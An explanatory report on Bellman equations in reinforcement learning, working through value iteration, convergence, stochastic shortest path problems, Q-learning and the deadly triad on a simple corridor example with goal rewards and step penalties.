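# How Bellman equations assign value to states: goal rewards, step penalties and other penalty terms in reinforcement learning

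## States, rewards and the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The hard part is that rewards can come long after the actions that led to them. A chess move may earn zero reward itself but decide a game that ends forty moves later. Many reinforcement-learning methods handle this delay by assigning each situation a value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, sets the value of a situation equal to the expected next reward plus the expected value of the next situation, which may be scaled down for delay.

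The designer of such a task chooses the rewards. A common scheme gives a one-time reward for reaching the goal, a small penalty for every step and a larger penalty for particular accidents. These all affect behaviour through the values, so to predict what a penalty will do, the designer must first work out how it changes the values.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions for each state, the rewards, and the probabilities of what follows each action. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent is in state $S_t$ and takes action $A_t$; one step later it receives the reward $R_{t+1}$ and finds itself in state $S_{t+1}$. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, put both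 consequences into a single function,

$$p(s', r \mid s, a),$$

the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$, given that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. For any fixed $s$ and $a$ these probabilities sum to 1.

Only the current state and action appear to the right of the bar because, given these, nothing earlier affects the probabilities. This is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a robot can open a door only with a key it picked up ten minutes ago, the state must record whether the robot has the key as well as whether it is at the door.

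Sutton and Barto count everything that the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment. They also place the computation of the reward in the environment, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task.

The running example is a corridor with a goal at one end and a wall at the other. Each cell has a number $n$, its distance in steps from the goal. In every cell the agent can step towards the goal or away from it, and both actions always work as intended (at the wall, a step away leaves the agent where it is). Every step carries a step penalty of $c = 1$. The step that reaches the goal also earns the goal reward $g = 10$, so the reward on that step is $10 - 1 = 9$.

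### Episodes and returns

Each run, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal. The goal is a terminal state, meaning that the episode ends there and the agent receives no more reward. The return, $G_t$, is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ on. An agent that walks straight to the goal from cell 3 receives rewards of −1, −1 and 9, so its return is 7.

Some tasks have no last step, and there the sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once more for each further step of delay:

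$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards the sum stays finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. Sutton and Barto also allow $\gamma = 1$, no discount at all, wherever the sum remains defined, for instance because every episode ends. The corridor uses $\gamma = 1$. (Discounting can also change which action is best, which is a separate matter from keeping sums finite.)

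Taking $\gamma$ out of every term but the first gives the relation on which everything else rests:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,(R_{t+2} + \gamma R_{t+3} + \cdots) = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$$

For this to hold on the last step too, the return from a terminal state must be defined as zero. Its value is therefore zero, however good or bad the ending was. A won game and a lost one can end in the same terminal state, because the reward for the final move already reflects the difference between them.

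The relation also makes returns easy to compute backwards from the end. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises has $\gamma = 0.5$ and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return is 0 after the last reward and 2 just before it. Going back one reward at a time gives $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, then $6 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$, then $2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6$, and $-1 + 0.5 \times 6 = 2$ for the whole sequence.

### Reward, value and the reward model

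A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions; $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, which need not be the action given by $\pi$, and follows $\pi$ from then on.

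A five-by-five grid in Sutton and Barto shows the difference between reward and value. Any action in a special cell A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a cell A′ on the bottom edge. Any action in a cell B gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to a cell B′ in the middle row. Bumping into the edge of the grid gives a reward of −1, every other move gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent moves at random, A has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent is likely to keep hitting the edge from A′. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward of 5. Under the best policy, with the same rewards, the value of A rises to 24.4 because the agent walks the four cells from A′ back to A and collects the 10 again every five steps.

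The rule that produces the rewards is called the reward model, though people use the phrase in two senses. In the corridor and the grid, a designer writes a rule that gives −1 per step and +10 at the goal. Anyone can read and check such a rule, but it can still be wrong. Sutton and Barto say the reward should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it. They warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

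In the second sense, the reward model is learned. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models collect human judgements, typically about which of two answers a person prefers, and fit a neural network that gives any answer a score, which is used as the reward. The Bellman equation works the same way in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the rewards are produced. Any reward model can fail to capture what its makers meant, but a learned one can also mispredict the human judgements, particularly on answers unlike those that people compared.

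### The equation for a fixed policy

The Bellman equation for a policy $\pi$ follows from the definition of value in a few lines. Start with the definition:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Replace the return by the next reward plus the discounted return after it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Now write the expectation out as a weighted sum. The policy supplies the weights for the actions, and $p$ supplies the weights for the next states and rewards:

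$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\Big[\, r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1} = s'\,] \Big]$$

The Markov property enters here. The inner expectation ought to depend on $s$, $a$ and $r$ as well as on $s'$, but once the next state is known, the way the agent got there has no bearing on what follows. What remains inside the brackets is the expected return from $s'$ under $\pi$, which is the definition of $V^\pi(s')$:

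$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, V^\pi(s') \,\big]$$

The equation can be checked at the centre cell of the grid, whose four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7 under the random policy. Every move from the centre has a reward of 0, so the equation gives $0.9 \times (2.3 + 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.7)/4 = 0.675$, which rounds to the published value of 0.7.

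There is one such equation per state, and with the policy fixed they are all linear. Hasegawa-Johnson, in *Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 university lecture, solves them together by inverting a matrix. The corridor is small enough to do by hand. Put the wall behind cell 4 and let the agent toss a fair coin at every step:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(1) &= \tfrac12 \cdot 9 + \tfrac12\,(-1 + V(2)) \\
V(2) &= -1 + \tfrac12 V(1) + \tfrac12 V(3) \\
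V(3) &= -1 + \tfrac12 V(2) + \tfrac12 V(4) \\
V(4) &= -1 + \tfrac12 V(3) + \tfrac12 V(4)
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is 2, −4, −8 and −10. From cell 4, the coin-tossing agent needs 20 steps on average, so its step penalties average 20 in total. Subtracting them from the goal reward of 10 gives −10.

For a policy that always steps away from the goal, the undiscounted equation at the wall is $V(4) = -1 + V(4)$. No number satisfies it, because the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step forever. In the corridor, undiscounted values are finite only for policies that are certain to reach the goal eventually. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation becomes $V(4) = -1 + 0.9V(4)$, and its solution is −10.

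### Bellman's problem and the principle of optimality

So far the policy has been given, but Bellman set out to find the best one. In the summer of 1949 he was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In his own account, reprinted in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002), his colleague Ed Paxson suggested that he work on multistage decision processes, in which each decision changes the situation for the next. Bellman named the subject dynamic programming, using "programming" to mean planning. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) lists intended uses that include running production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery and managing the stocks of department stores and military establishments.

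Comparing the returns of every possible sequence of decisions quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Four possible moves at each of twenty steps make $4^{20}$ sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and Bellman called the method virtually impossible where chance affects the outcomes. His solution was to look for a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state the decision-maker is in, which makes a complete plan unnecessary.

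The principle of optimality makes this usable. Whatever the first decision and the state it led to, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for that state. Otherwise, replacing them with better ones would improve the whole policy. In Dreyfus's extracts, another colleague, Oliver Gross, objected that the principle was not rigorous. "Of course not," Bellman replied. "It's not even precise." He wanted it to guide intuition, and the equations he derived from it could then be proved separately.

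Bellman equations start from the last decision and work backwards. The best result from a state with $N$ decisions left is the maximum, over the possible first decisions, of the best result from the next state with $N-1$ left. On a five-by-five grid with four moves and twenty steps, this takes 2,000 evaluations (20 steps × 25 cells × 4 moves), compared with about a trillion if every sequence of moves were evaluated separately.

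One of Bellman's examples already looks much like a modern reinforcement-learning task. Two mines hold amounts $x$ and $y$ of gold, and there is one delicate machine to dig with. In the first mine it digs out a fraction $r$ of the gold with probability $p$, and otherwise breaks beyond repair; in the second mine the corresponding numbers are $s$ and $q$. The most gold that anyone can expect is

$$f(x,y) = \max\big\{\, p\,[\,rx + f((1-r)x,\, y)\,],\;\; q\,[\,sy + f(x,\, (1-s)y)\,] \,\big\}$$

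A broken machine is a terminal state with value zero, so the chance of breaking adds no term of its own. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) studied a recurrence of this kind with a maximum over decisions. It had come up in a problem about replacing industrial equipment.

### The optimality equations

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$. In a finite MDP at least one policy achieves it in every state at once, so there is no need to trade one starting point against another. The Bellman optimality equation differs from the equation for a fixed policy in one place. Where the earlier equation averages over the actions that the policy might take, this one takes the maximum:

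$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, V^*(s') \,\big]$$

For action values the first action is already fixed, so the maximum moves inside and applies to the next one:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') \,\big]$$

The optimal value of a state is the highest optimal action value available in it, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. Hasegawa-Johnson points out that the maximum makes the Bellman equations nonlinear, so inverting a matrix no longer solves them. The usual methods instead apply the equations repeatedly until the values converge.

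The corridor can be solved without such methods. The goal is terminal, so its value is 0. A step towards the goal from cell 1 gives $9 + 0 = 9$. A step away leads to cell 2, from which the agent needs at least two more steps and so can return at most $10 - 2 = 8$. Subtracting 1 for the step away leaves at most 7, so $V^*(1) = 9$. A step towards the goal gives $-1 + 9 = 8$ from cell 2, $-1 + 8 = 7$ from cell 3, and $-1 + 7 = 6$ from cell 4. Stepping away is always worse, because each extra step subtracts 1 and the goal reward stays the same. In general $V^*(n) = g - cn$, which here is $10 - n$.

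| Distance $n$ | $V$, coin-tossing policy | $V^*$, best policy | $Q^*$, step towards | $Q^*$, step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | −4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | −8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 (at the wall) | −10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

With $Q^*$, the agent finds the best action by comparing action values, which in cell 2 are 8 and 6. With $V^*$ alone, it has to look one step ahead, so it must know $p$. Neither method needs to look further ahead, because the value of the next state already includes all later rewards. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with golf, where each stroke has a reward of −1. The value of the tee is −3 under the best play, two drives and a putt, and −6 for a player who only putts. To pick the right club, the player needs only the two action values at the ball's current position.

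The same method applies when outcomes depend on chance, though the arithmetic is more complicated. In a quiz show that Hasegawa-Johnson works through, a contestant may stop after any correct answer and keep the winnings, but a wrong answer forfeits everything. After three correct answers, the contestant has \$11,100. The fourth question would raise this to \$61,100, but the chance of success is only 1 in 10, so going on has an expected value of \$6,110 and stopping is better. The value of having three answers right is therefore \$11,100. The chance of answering the third question correctly is 1 in 2, so attempting it is worth \$5,550, compared with \$1,100 for stopping, and going on is better. The chance for the second question is 3 in 4, so attempting it is worth \$4,162.50, compared with \$100 for stopping. Being able to stop later raises the value of attempting the earlier questions. If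 the contestant had to attempt the fourth question, attempting the third would be worth only \$3,055.

Hasegawa-Johnson attaches rewards to states, while Sutton and Barto attach them to steps. Both conventions are common. Under the state convention, a goal state with a reward of 10 has a value of 10 rather than zero. The corridor's other values are still 9, 8, 7 and 6 if there is no discount, but with a discount the state convention multiplies the goal reward by an extra factor of $\gamma$. Published values for what looks like the same task can differ for this reason alone. In this report, rewards belong to steps and terminal states have value zero.

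A penalty for a particular event goes into the equation in the same way as any other reward, weighted by its probability. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. With a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. A search leaves the battery low with probability $\beta$ and earns $r_s$ cans on average. Otherwise the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. The optimality equation for the low state is

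$$V^*(\text{low}) = \max\begin{cases}
\beta r_s - 3(1-\beta) + \gamma\,[\,(1-\beta)\,V^*(\text{high}) + \beta\, V^*(\text{low})\,] & \text{search}\\
r_w + \gamma\, V^*(\text{low}) & \text{wait}\\
\gamma\, V^*(\text{high}) & \text{recharge}
\end{cases}$$

where $r_w$ is the average number of cans from waiting. The first line has a catch in it. A rescued robot ends up with a full battery, exactly as if it had gone to recharge, so the accident brings a benefit along with the penalty. A search that was certain to kill the battery ($\beta = 0$) would be worth just 3 less than recharging, and it is only that 3 which makes running flat worse than going home. Set the penalty to zero and the robot loses nothing by running flat.

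Equations this small can be solved exactly, but those for most tasks cannot, because the designer does not know $p$, the state omits relevant information, or there are too many states. Backgammon's rules are fully known, but it has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its optimality equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Learning algorithms therefore estimate $V$ or $Q$ and correct the estimates with experience.

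## How value spreads from state to state

The Bellman optimality equation also works as an update rule. Take any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, V_k(s') \,\big]$$

Updating one state's value with the Bellman equation is called a backup, and updating every state once is called a sweep. Value iteration repeats sweeps until the values stop changing. Terminal states keep their value of zero throughout.

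### Value iteration on the corridor

All four cells of the corridor start with a value of zero. The step penalty is 1, the goal reward is 10 and there is no discount. In the first sweep, cell 1 gets 9 from stepping to the goal, and the other three cells get −1 because their neighbours are still at zero. In the second sweep, cell 2 rises to 8 because cell 1 now has a value of 9, while cells 3 and 4 drop to −2 because their neighbours are all at −1.

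| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The goal's value moves back one cell per sweep, and the cells it has not reached only accumulate step penalties. This happens because the values start at zero, so $V_k(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect in $k$ steps from $s$. Cell 4 is four steps from the goal, so with three steps or fewer the agent can only lose 1 per step. Hasegawa-Johnson compares value iteration to a breadth-first search because each sweep extends the lookahead by one step. Stopping too early can leave the agent with no guidance. After two sweeps, for example, stepping towards the goal from cell 4 and bumping into the wall both have a value of −3.

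Each sweep in the table uses only values from the previous row. A program can instead overwrite each value immediately and use it in the next backup. The order of the backups then matters too. Updating the corridor from cell 1 to cell 4 gives 9, 8, 7 and 6 in a single sweep, while updating it from cell 4 to cell 1 still takes four sweeps.

When every action has only one possible outcome, value iteration finishes in at most as many sweeps as there are states, as *Label-setting methods for Multimode Stochastic Shortest Path problems on graphs* (2007) notes, provided every state has a path to the goal and no loop earns a net reward. When outcomes are random, it generally never reaches the exact values. Suppose the step from cell 1 to the goal succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The backup for that action is then $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times (-1 + V(1))$, or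 $7 + 0.2\,V(1)$. Starting from $V(1) = 0$, repeated backups give 7, 8.4, 8.68, 8.736 and so on, approaching 8.75 but never reaching it.

Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture shows the same spreading on a grid of three rows and four columns, where a robot looks for a diamond worth 1 and avoids a fire worth −1. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8, slips to each side with probability 0.1, and loses 0.04 per step. After two sweeps, the cell beside the diamond has a value of 0.75, and every other ordinary cell has a value of −0.08, the sum of two step penalties.

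### How fast the errors shrink

With $\gamma$ below 1, value iteration converges from any starting values, and the proof is short. Take two sets of values, $V$ and $U$, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them in any state. Apply one sweep to both. For a given state and action the rewards and probabilities are the same in both cases, so the two results differ by

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,V(s') - U(s')\,\big].$$

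The sum is a weighted average of differences that are all at most $d$ in size, so the results differ by at most $\gamma d$.

The sweep then takes the maximum over actions. Let $a$ be the best action under $V$. Its value under $U$ is at most $\gamma d$ lower, and the maximum for $U$ is at least that value. So the maximum for $U$ is at most $\gamma d$ below the maximum for $V$. Swapping $V$ and $U$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so after one sweep the two sets of values differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every state.

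Now let $U$ be the optimal values $V^*$, which a sweep leaves unchanged. The difference $d$ is then the largest error in $V$, and each sweep multiplies it by at most $\gamma$. It also follows that the equation has only one solution. If there were two, a sweep would leave both unchanged, so their difference would satisfy $d \le \gamma d$, which is possible only if $d = 0$. An update that shrinks the difference between any two sets of values by at least a fixed factor below 1 is called a contraction.

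After $k$ sweeps, the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial size. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes 44 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. These are worst cases, and a particular task can converge much faster. The corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, reaches its exact values of 9, 7.1, 5.39 and 3.851 after only four sweeps.

A running program can't compute the error in its values, because that would require knowing $V^*$, but it can measure how much the last sweep changed them. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, gives the standard bound: the largest error before a sweep is at most the largest change during it, divided by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a sweep that changes no value by more than 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the values were within 1 of the correct ones. The error can be that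 large. For example, a state that gives no reward and always leads back to itself has a true value of 0. If its current estimate is 1, a sweep lowers it to 0.99, a change of only 0.01 when the error was 1.

### Values as visit counts

For a fixed policy the equations are linear. Let $r_\pi$ be the list of expected next rewards, one for each state, and let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other non-terminal state. Then

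$$V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi .$$

The inverse has a useful interpretation. It equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \cdots$, and the entry of $P_\pi^t$ for the pair $(s, s')$ is the probability that an agent starting in $s$ is in $s'$ after $t$ steps. Adding these probabilities over all $t$, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, gives the discounted expected number of visits to $s'$. Call it $N(s,s')$. The value of a state is then

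$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} N(s,s')\, r_\pi(s').$$

Each reward counts in proportion to how often the agent visits the state that gives it. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (Francis-Staite, 2022) derives the same inverse and series for undiscounted tasks, with costs in place of rewards.

For the coin-tossing agent in the corridor, with no discount, the expected visits are:

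| Starting cell | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 | Visits to 4 | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Each visit to cell 1 has an expected reward of 4 (half of 9 plus half of −1), and each visit to any other cell has a reward of −1. Multiplying these rewards by the expected number of visits to each cell, starting from cell 4, gives $2 \times 4 - 4 - 6 - 8 = -10$, the same value found earlier by solving the equations.

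The table also shows what an extra penalty would do. A penalty of 0.5 for every visit to cell 3 would lower the value of cell 4 by 3 and the value of cell 1 by 1. As long as the policy stays the same, the effect of any penalty is its size times the expected number of times the agent incurs it. If the agent can change its policy in response, the visit counts change too, and this rule no longer gives the whole effect.

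With a discount, later visits count for less. An agent that walks straight to the goal from cell 4 visits each cell once, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ these visits count as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The value of cell 4 is $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \times 9$, again 3.851.

The search for the best policy can also use visit counts instead of values. Francis-Staite formulates this search as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the constraint is that visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. With one start in each cell of the corridor, the best solution has four visits to cell 1, three to cell 2, two to cell 3 and one to cell 4. The total reward is $4 \times 9 - 3 - 2 - 1 = 30$, which is also the sum of the optimal values 9, 8,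 7 and 6. To follow the resulting policy, the agent takes each action in a state in proportion to that action's count.

Policy iteration, another classical method, solves the linear system for the values of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best according to those values, and repeats. In the corridor, one switch is enough when starting from the coin-tossing values of 2, −4, −8 and −10, because a step towards the goal already looks better than a step away in every cell. The method must eventually stop because finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many policies, but Hasegawa-Johnson warns that a bad first guess can make it slow.

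### Tasks without a discount

The contraction proof needs $\gamma$ below 1, but the corridor has $\gamma = 1$. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, gives the theory for this case. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent has to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected cost, and chance may affect where each action leads. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed. A policy is proper if it is certain to reach a terminal state eventually from every state, and improper otherwise.

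Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis require that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one state. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) states the second condition in terms of rewards: every improper policy must have a value of minus infinity from at least one state. With finitely many states and actions, these conditions guarantee that the Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution, that value iteration converges to it from any starting values, and that policy iteration finds an optimal policy if it starts from a proper one. The corridor satisfies both conditions, since walking straight to the goal always ends the episode and an agent that never reaches the goal is penalized 1 per step forever.

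But convergence can be slow. If every cell in the corridor starts with a value of 100 instead of zero, avoiding the goal looks attractive, because the agent seems to keep a future worth 100 and lose only 1 per step. Each sweep lowers these inflated values by just 1, so it takes 94 sweeps to get all four cells right. The error falls by a fixed amount per sweep rather than by a fixed factor. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that the update is not a contraction in general, using a single state where the agent can end with a penalty of 2 or stay with a penalty of 1. Hansen found that the update does behave like a contraction if value iteration starts from the values of a proper policy, which can be too low but never too high.

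If all policies are proper, a slightly weaker form of the contraction holds. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, it has at least a probability $\rho$ of finishing within $m$ steps. Then every $m$ sweeps multiply the largest error by at most $1-\rho$. Discounting is a special case. Hansen describes the well-known conversion of a discounted task into an undiscounted one that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every action. Every policy in the converted task is proper, with $m = 1$ and $\rho = 1-\gamma$, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as before.

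The second condition fails as soon as the agent can go round in circles for free. Remove the step penalty from the corridor, so that the only reward is 10 at the goal. The equations become

$$\begin{aligned}
V(1) &= \max\{10,\; V(2)\} \\
V(2) &= \max\{V(1),\; V(3)\} \\
V(3) &= \max\{V(2),\; V(4)\} \\
V(4) &= \max\{V(3),\; V(4)\}
\end{aligned}$$

The correct value is 10 everywhere, but 50 everywhere also satisfies all four equations, as does any other number above 10. Value iteration reaches 10 in four sweeps when it starts from zeros, but stays at 50 when it starts there. An agent using the values of 50 would compare 10 for finishing with 50 for stepping back into cell 2, so it would never finish. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a two-state example with the same problem. In both examples, the endless policy is not optimal, but its return of zero is finite, which is enough to allow more than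 one solution.

Any positive step penalty removes the corridor's false solutions, because if two neighbouring cells each took their value from the other, each value would have to be lower than the other by the penalty, which is impossible. Francis-Staite mentions the same fix for zero costs, which is to add a small amount to each cost and study what happens as that amount approaches zero.

Sometimes, though, the best policy is never to finish. Suppose finishing gives a reward of −2 and waiting gives 0. The equation is $V = \max\{-2, V\}$, and every number from −2 upwards satisfies it. Waiting for ever has a return of 0, and the best policy that finishes has a return of −2. Value iteration gives 0 if it starts at 0, and −2 if it starts at −5. For tasks whose rewards are never positive, Bertsekas (2017) showed in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that adding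 a small penalty to every step and then letting it shrink to zero gives the best value among the policies that finish, here −2. So an arbitrarily small step penalty can change the optimal value by a finite amount, because it makes waiting for ever worse than finishing.

### Learning from samples

A learning agent usually doesn't know $p$ and only observes individual steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, performs a backup with one such step in place of the weighted sum. For a fixed policy, the agent first computes the temporal-difference error,

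$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t),$$

which is the gap between the new estimate of the return and the old one. It then moves the old estimate part of the way:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \eta\, \delta_t .$$

The step size $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A single error reflects both mistakes in the estimates and chance. If the values satisfy the Bellman equation, the errors average zero in every state, so the estimates don't tend to drift.

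Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does the same for the optimality equation. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

Because of the maximum, the update values $s'$ as if the agent will act as well as possible from then on, whatever it actually does. Q-learning can therefore estimate the best policy while the agent follows a different one, which makes it an off-policy method.

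In the corridor, let all action values start at 0, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and suppose that the agent happens to walk straight from cell 4 to the goal. The first three steps each have a reward of −1 and lead to a cell whose values are still 0, so each of the three actions gets a value of −0.5. The last step has a reward of 9, and its action value rises to 4.5. In the next episode the agent steps from cell 2 to cell 1 again. The update is

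$$Q(2, \text{towards}) \leftarrow -0.5 + 0.5 \times \big[-1 + \max\{4.5,\, 0\} - (-0.5)\big] = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 4 = 1.5 .$$

The true value is 8, so several more visits are needed. As in value iteration, the goal reward has moved back one cell, but this time it took a whole episode. (After the first episode, the untried action in cell 2 still has its initial value of 0 and so looks better than −0.5, which shows how initial values can guide exploration.)

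Multi-step returns speed this up by using several actual rewards before relying on an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 1$, this is the target of ordinary TD learning. If $n$ extends to the end of the episode, the target contains no estimate, and the method is called Monte Carlo learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that eligibility traces connect these two methods and the cases in between.

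On the first straight walk from cell 4, with all state values at zero, only cell 1's one-step target includes the goal reward. With three-step targets, cells 1, 2 and 3 get targets of 9, 8 and 7, while cell 4 gets −3. With full returns, cell 4 also gets its correct value of 6. For a fixed policy, one sweep of exact $n$-step backups multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma^n$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 10$ the hundredfold reduction is guaranteed after 46 sweeps instead of 459.

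Longer returns are noisier, however, because they add up more random rewards. They also depend on the agent's actions along the way. If the agent had wandered for 20 steps before reaching the goal, the full return from cell 4 would have been −10. That is a fair sample for a policy that chooses moves by coin toss, but a poor estimate of the 6 that the best policy achieves. Off-policy methods therefore have to correct long returns or use shorter ones.

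Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values when a table stores a separate number for every state and action. The standard proofs need finitely many states and actions, and rewards that do not vary too widely. The agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, because a value that it stops updating may stay wrong. The step sizes must also shrink at the right rate. Their sum must be infinite so that the estimates can recover from any starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise dies out. A step size of $1/k$ on the $k$th update of an action value satisfies both conditions. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating in a task with random rewards or transitions.

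For undiscounted tasks, Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof that Q-learning converges assumed that the estimates stay bounded, which is automatic only with a discount. *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* later proved that they do stay bounded, with probability one, for the most common kinds of stochastic shortest path problem.

### When a neural network estimates the values

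None of these guarantees automatically holds when a neural network estimates the values. Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table. In text generation, for example, every distinct partial answer is a separate state. A network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with just two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The discount factor is 0.99, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. A single adjustable number $\theta$ replaces the table of values, with $V(1) = \theta$ and $V(2) = 2\theta$. This approximation can represent the true values exactly, by setting $\theta$ to 0.

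If $\theta$ is positive, an update in state 1 moves $V(1) = \theta$ toward a target of $0.99 \times 2\theta = 1.98\theta$, which raises $\theta$. But this raises $V(2)$ twice as fast as $V(1)$, so the target moves further away. An update in state 2 moves $V(2) = 2\theta$ toward $1.98\theta$, which lowers $\theta$ only slightly. If 99% of the updates are in state 1, the average update multiplies $\theta$ by about $1 + 0.97\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\theta$ grows a hundredfold in about 50 updates and keeps growing indefinitely.

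An agent that learned only from its own continuing experience would not have this problem. It would leave state 1 after one step and spend the rest of its time in state 2, where every update lowers $\theta$. The estimates stay stable as long as less than about 4% of the updates are in state 1. The divergence therefore requires three things together, which researchers call the deadly triad: an approximation that ties states together, targets that contain the algorithm's own estimates (bootstrapping), and data distributed differently from what the policy would produce. The lecture note cites experiments from 2021 in which neural networks showed the same behaviour.

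*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain two early results. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, succeeded with bootstrapping and a neural network, but it learned on-policy, from games played by the policy it was evaluating. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a six-state task with off-policy data in which the weights of a linear approximation grew without limit.

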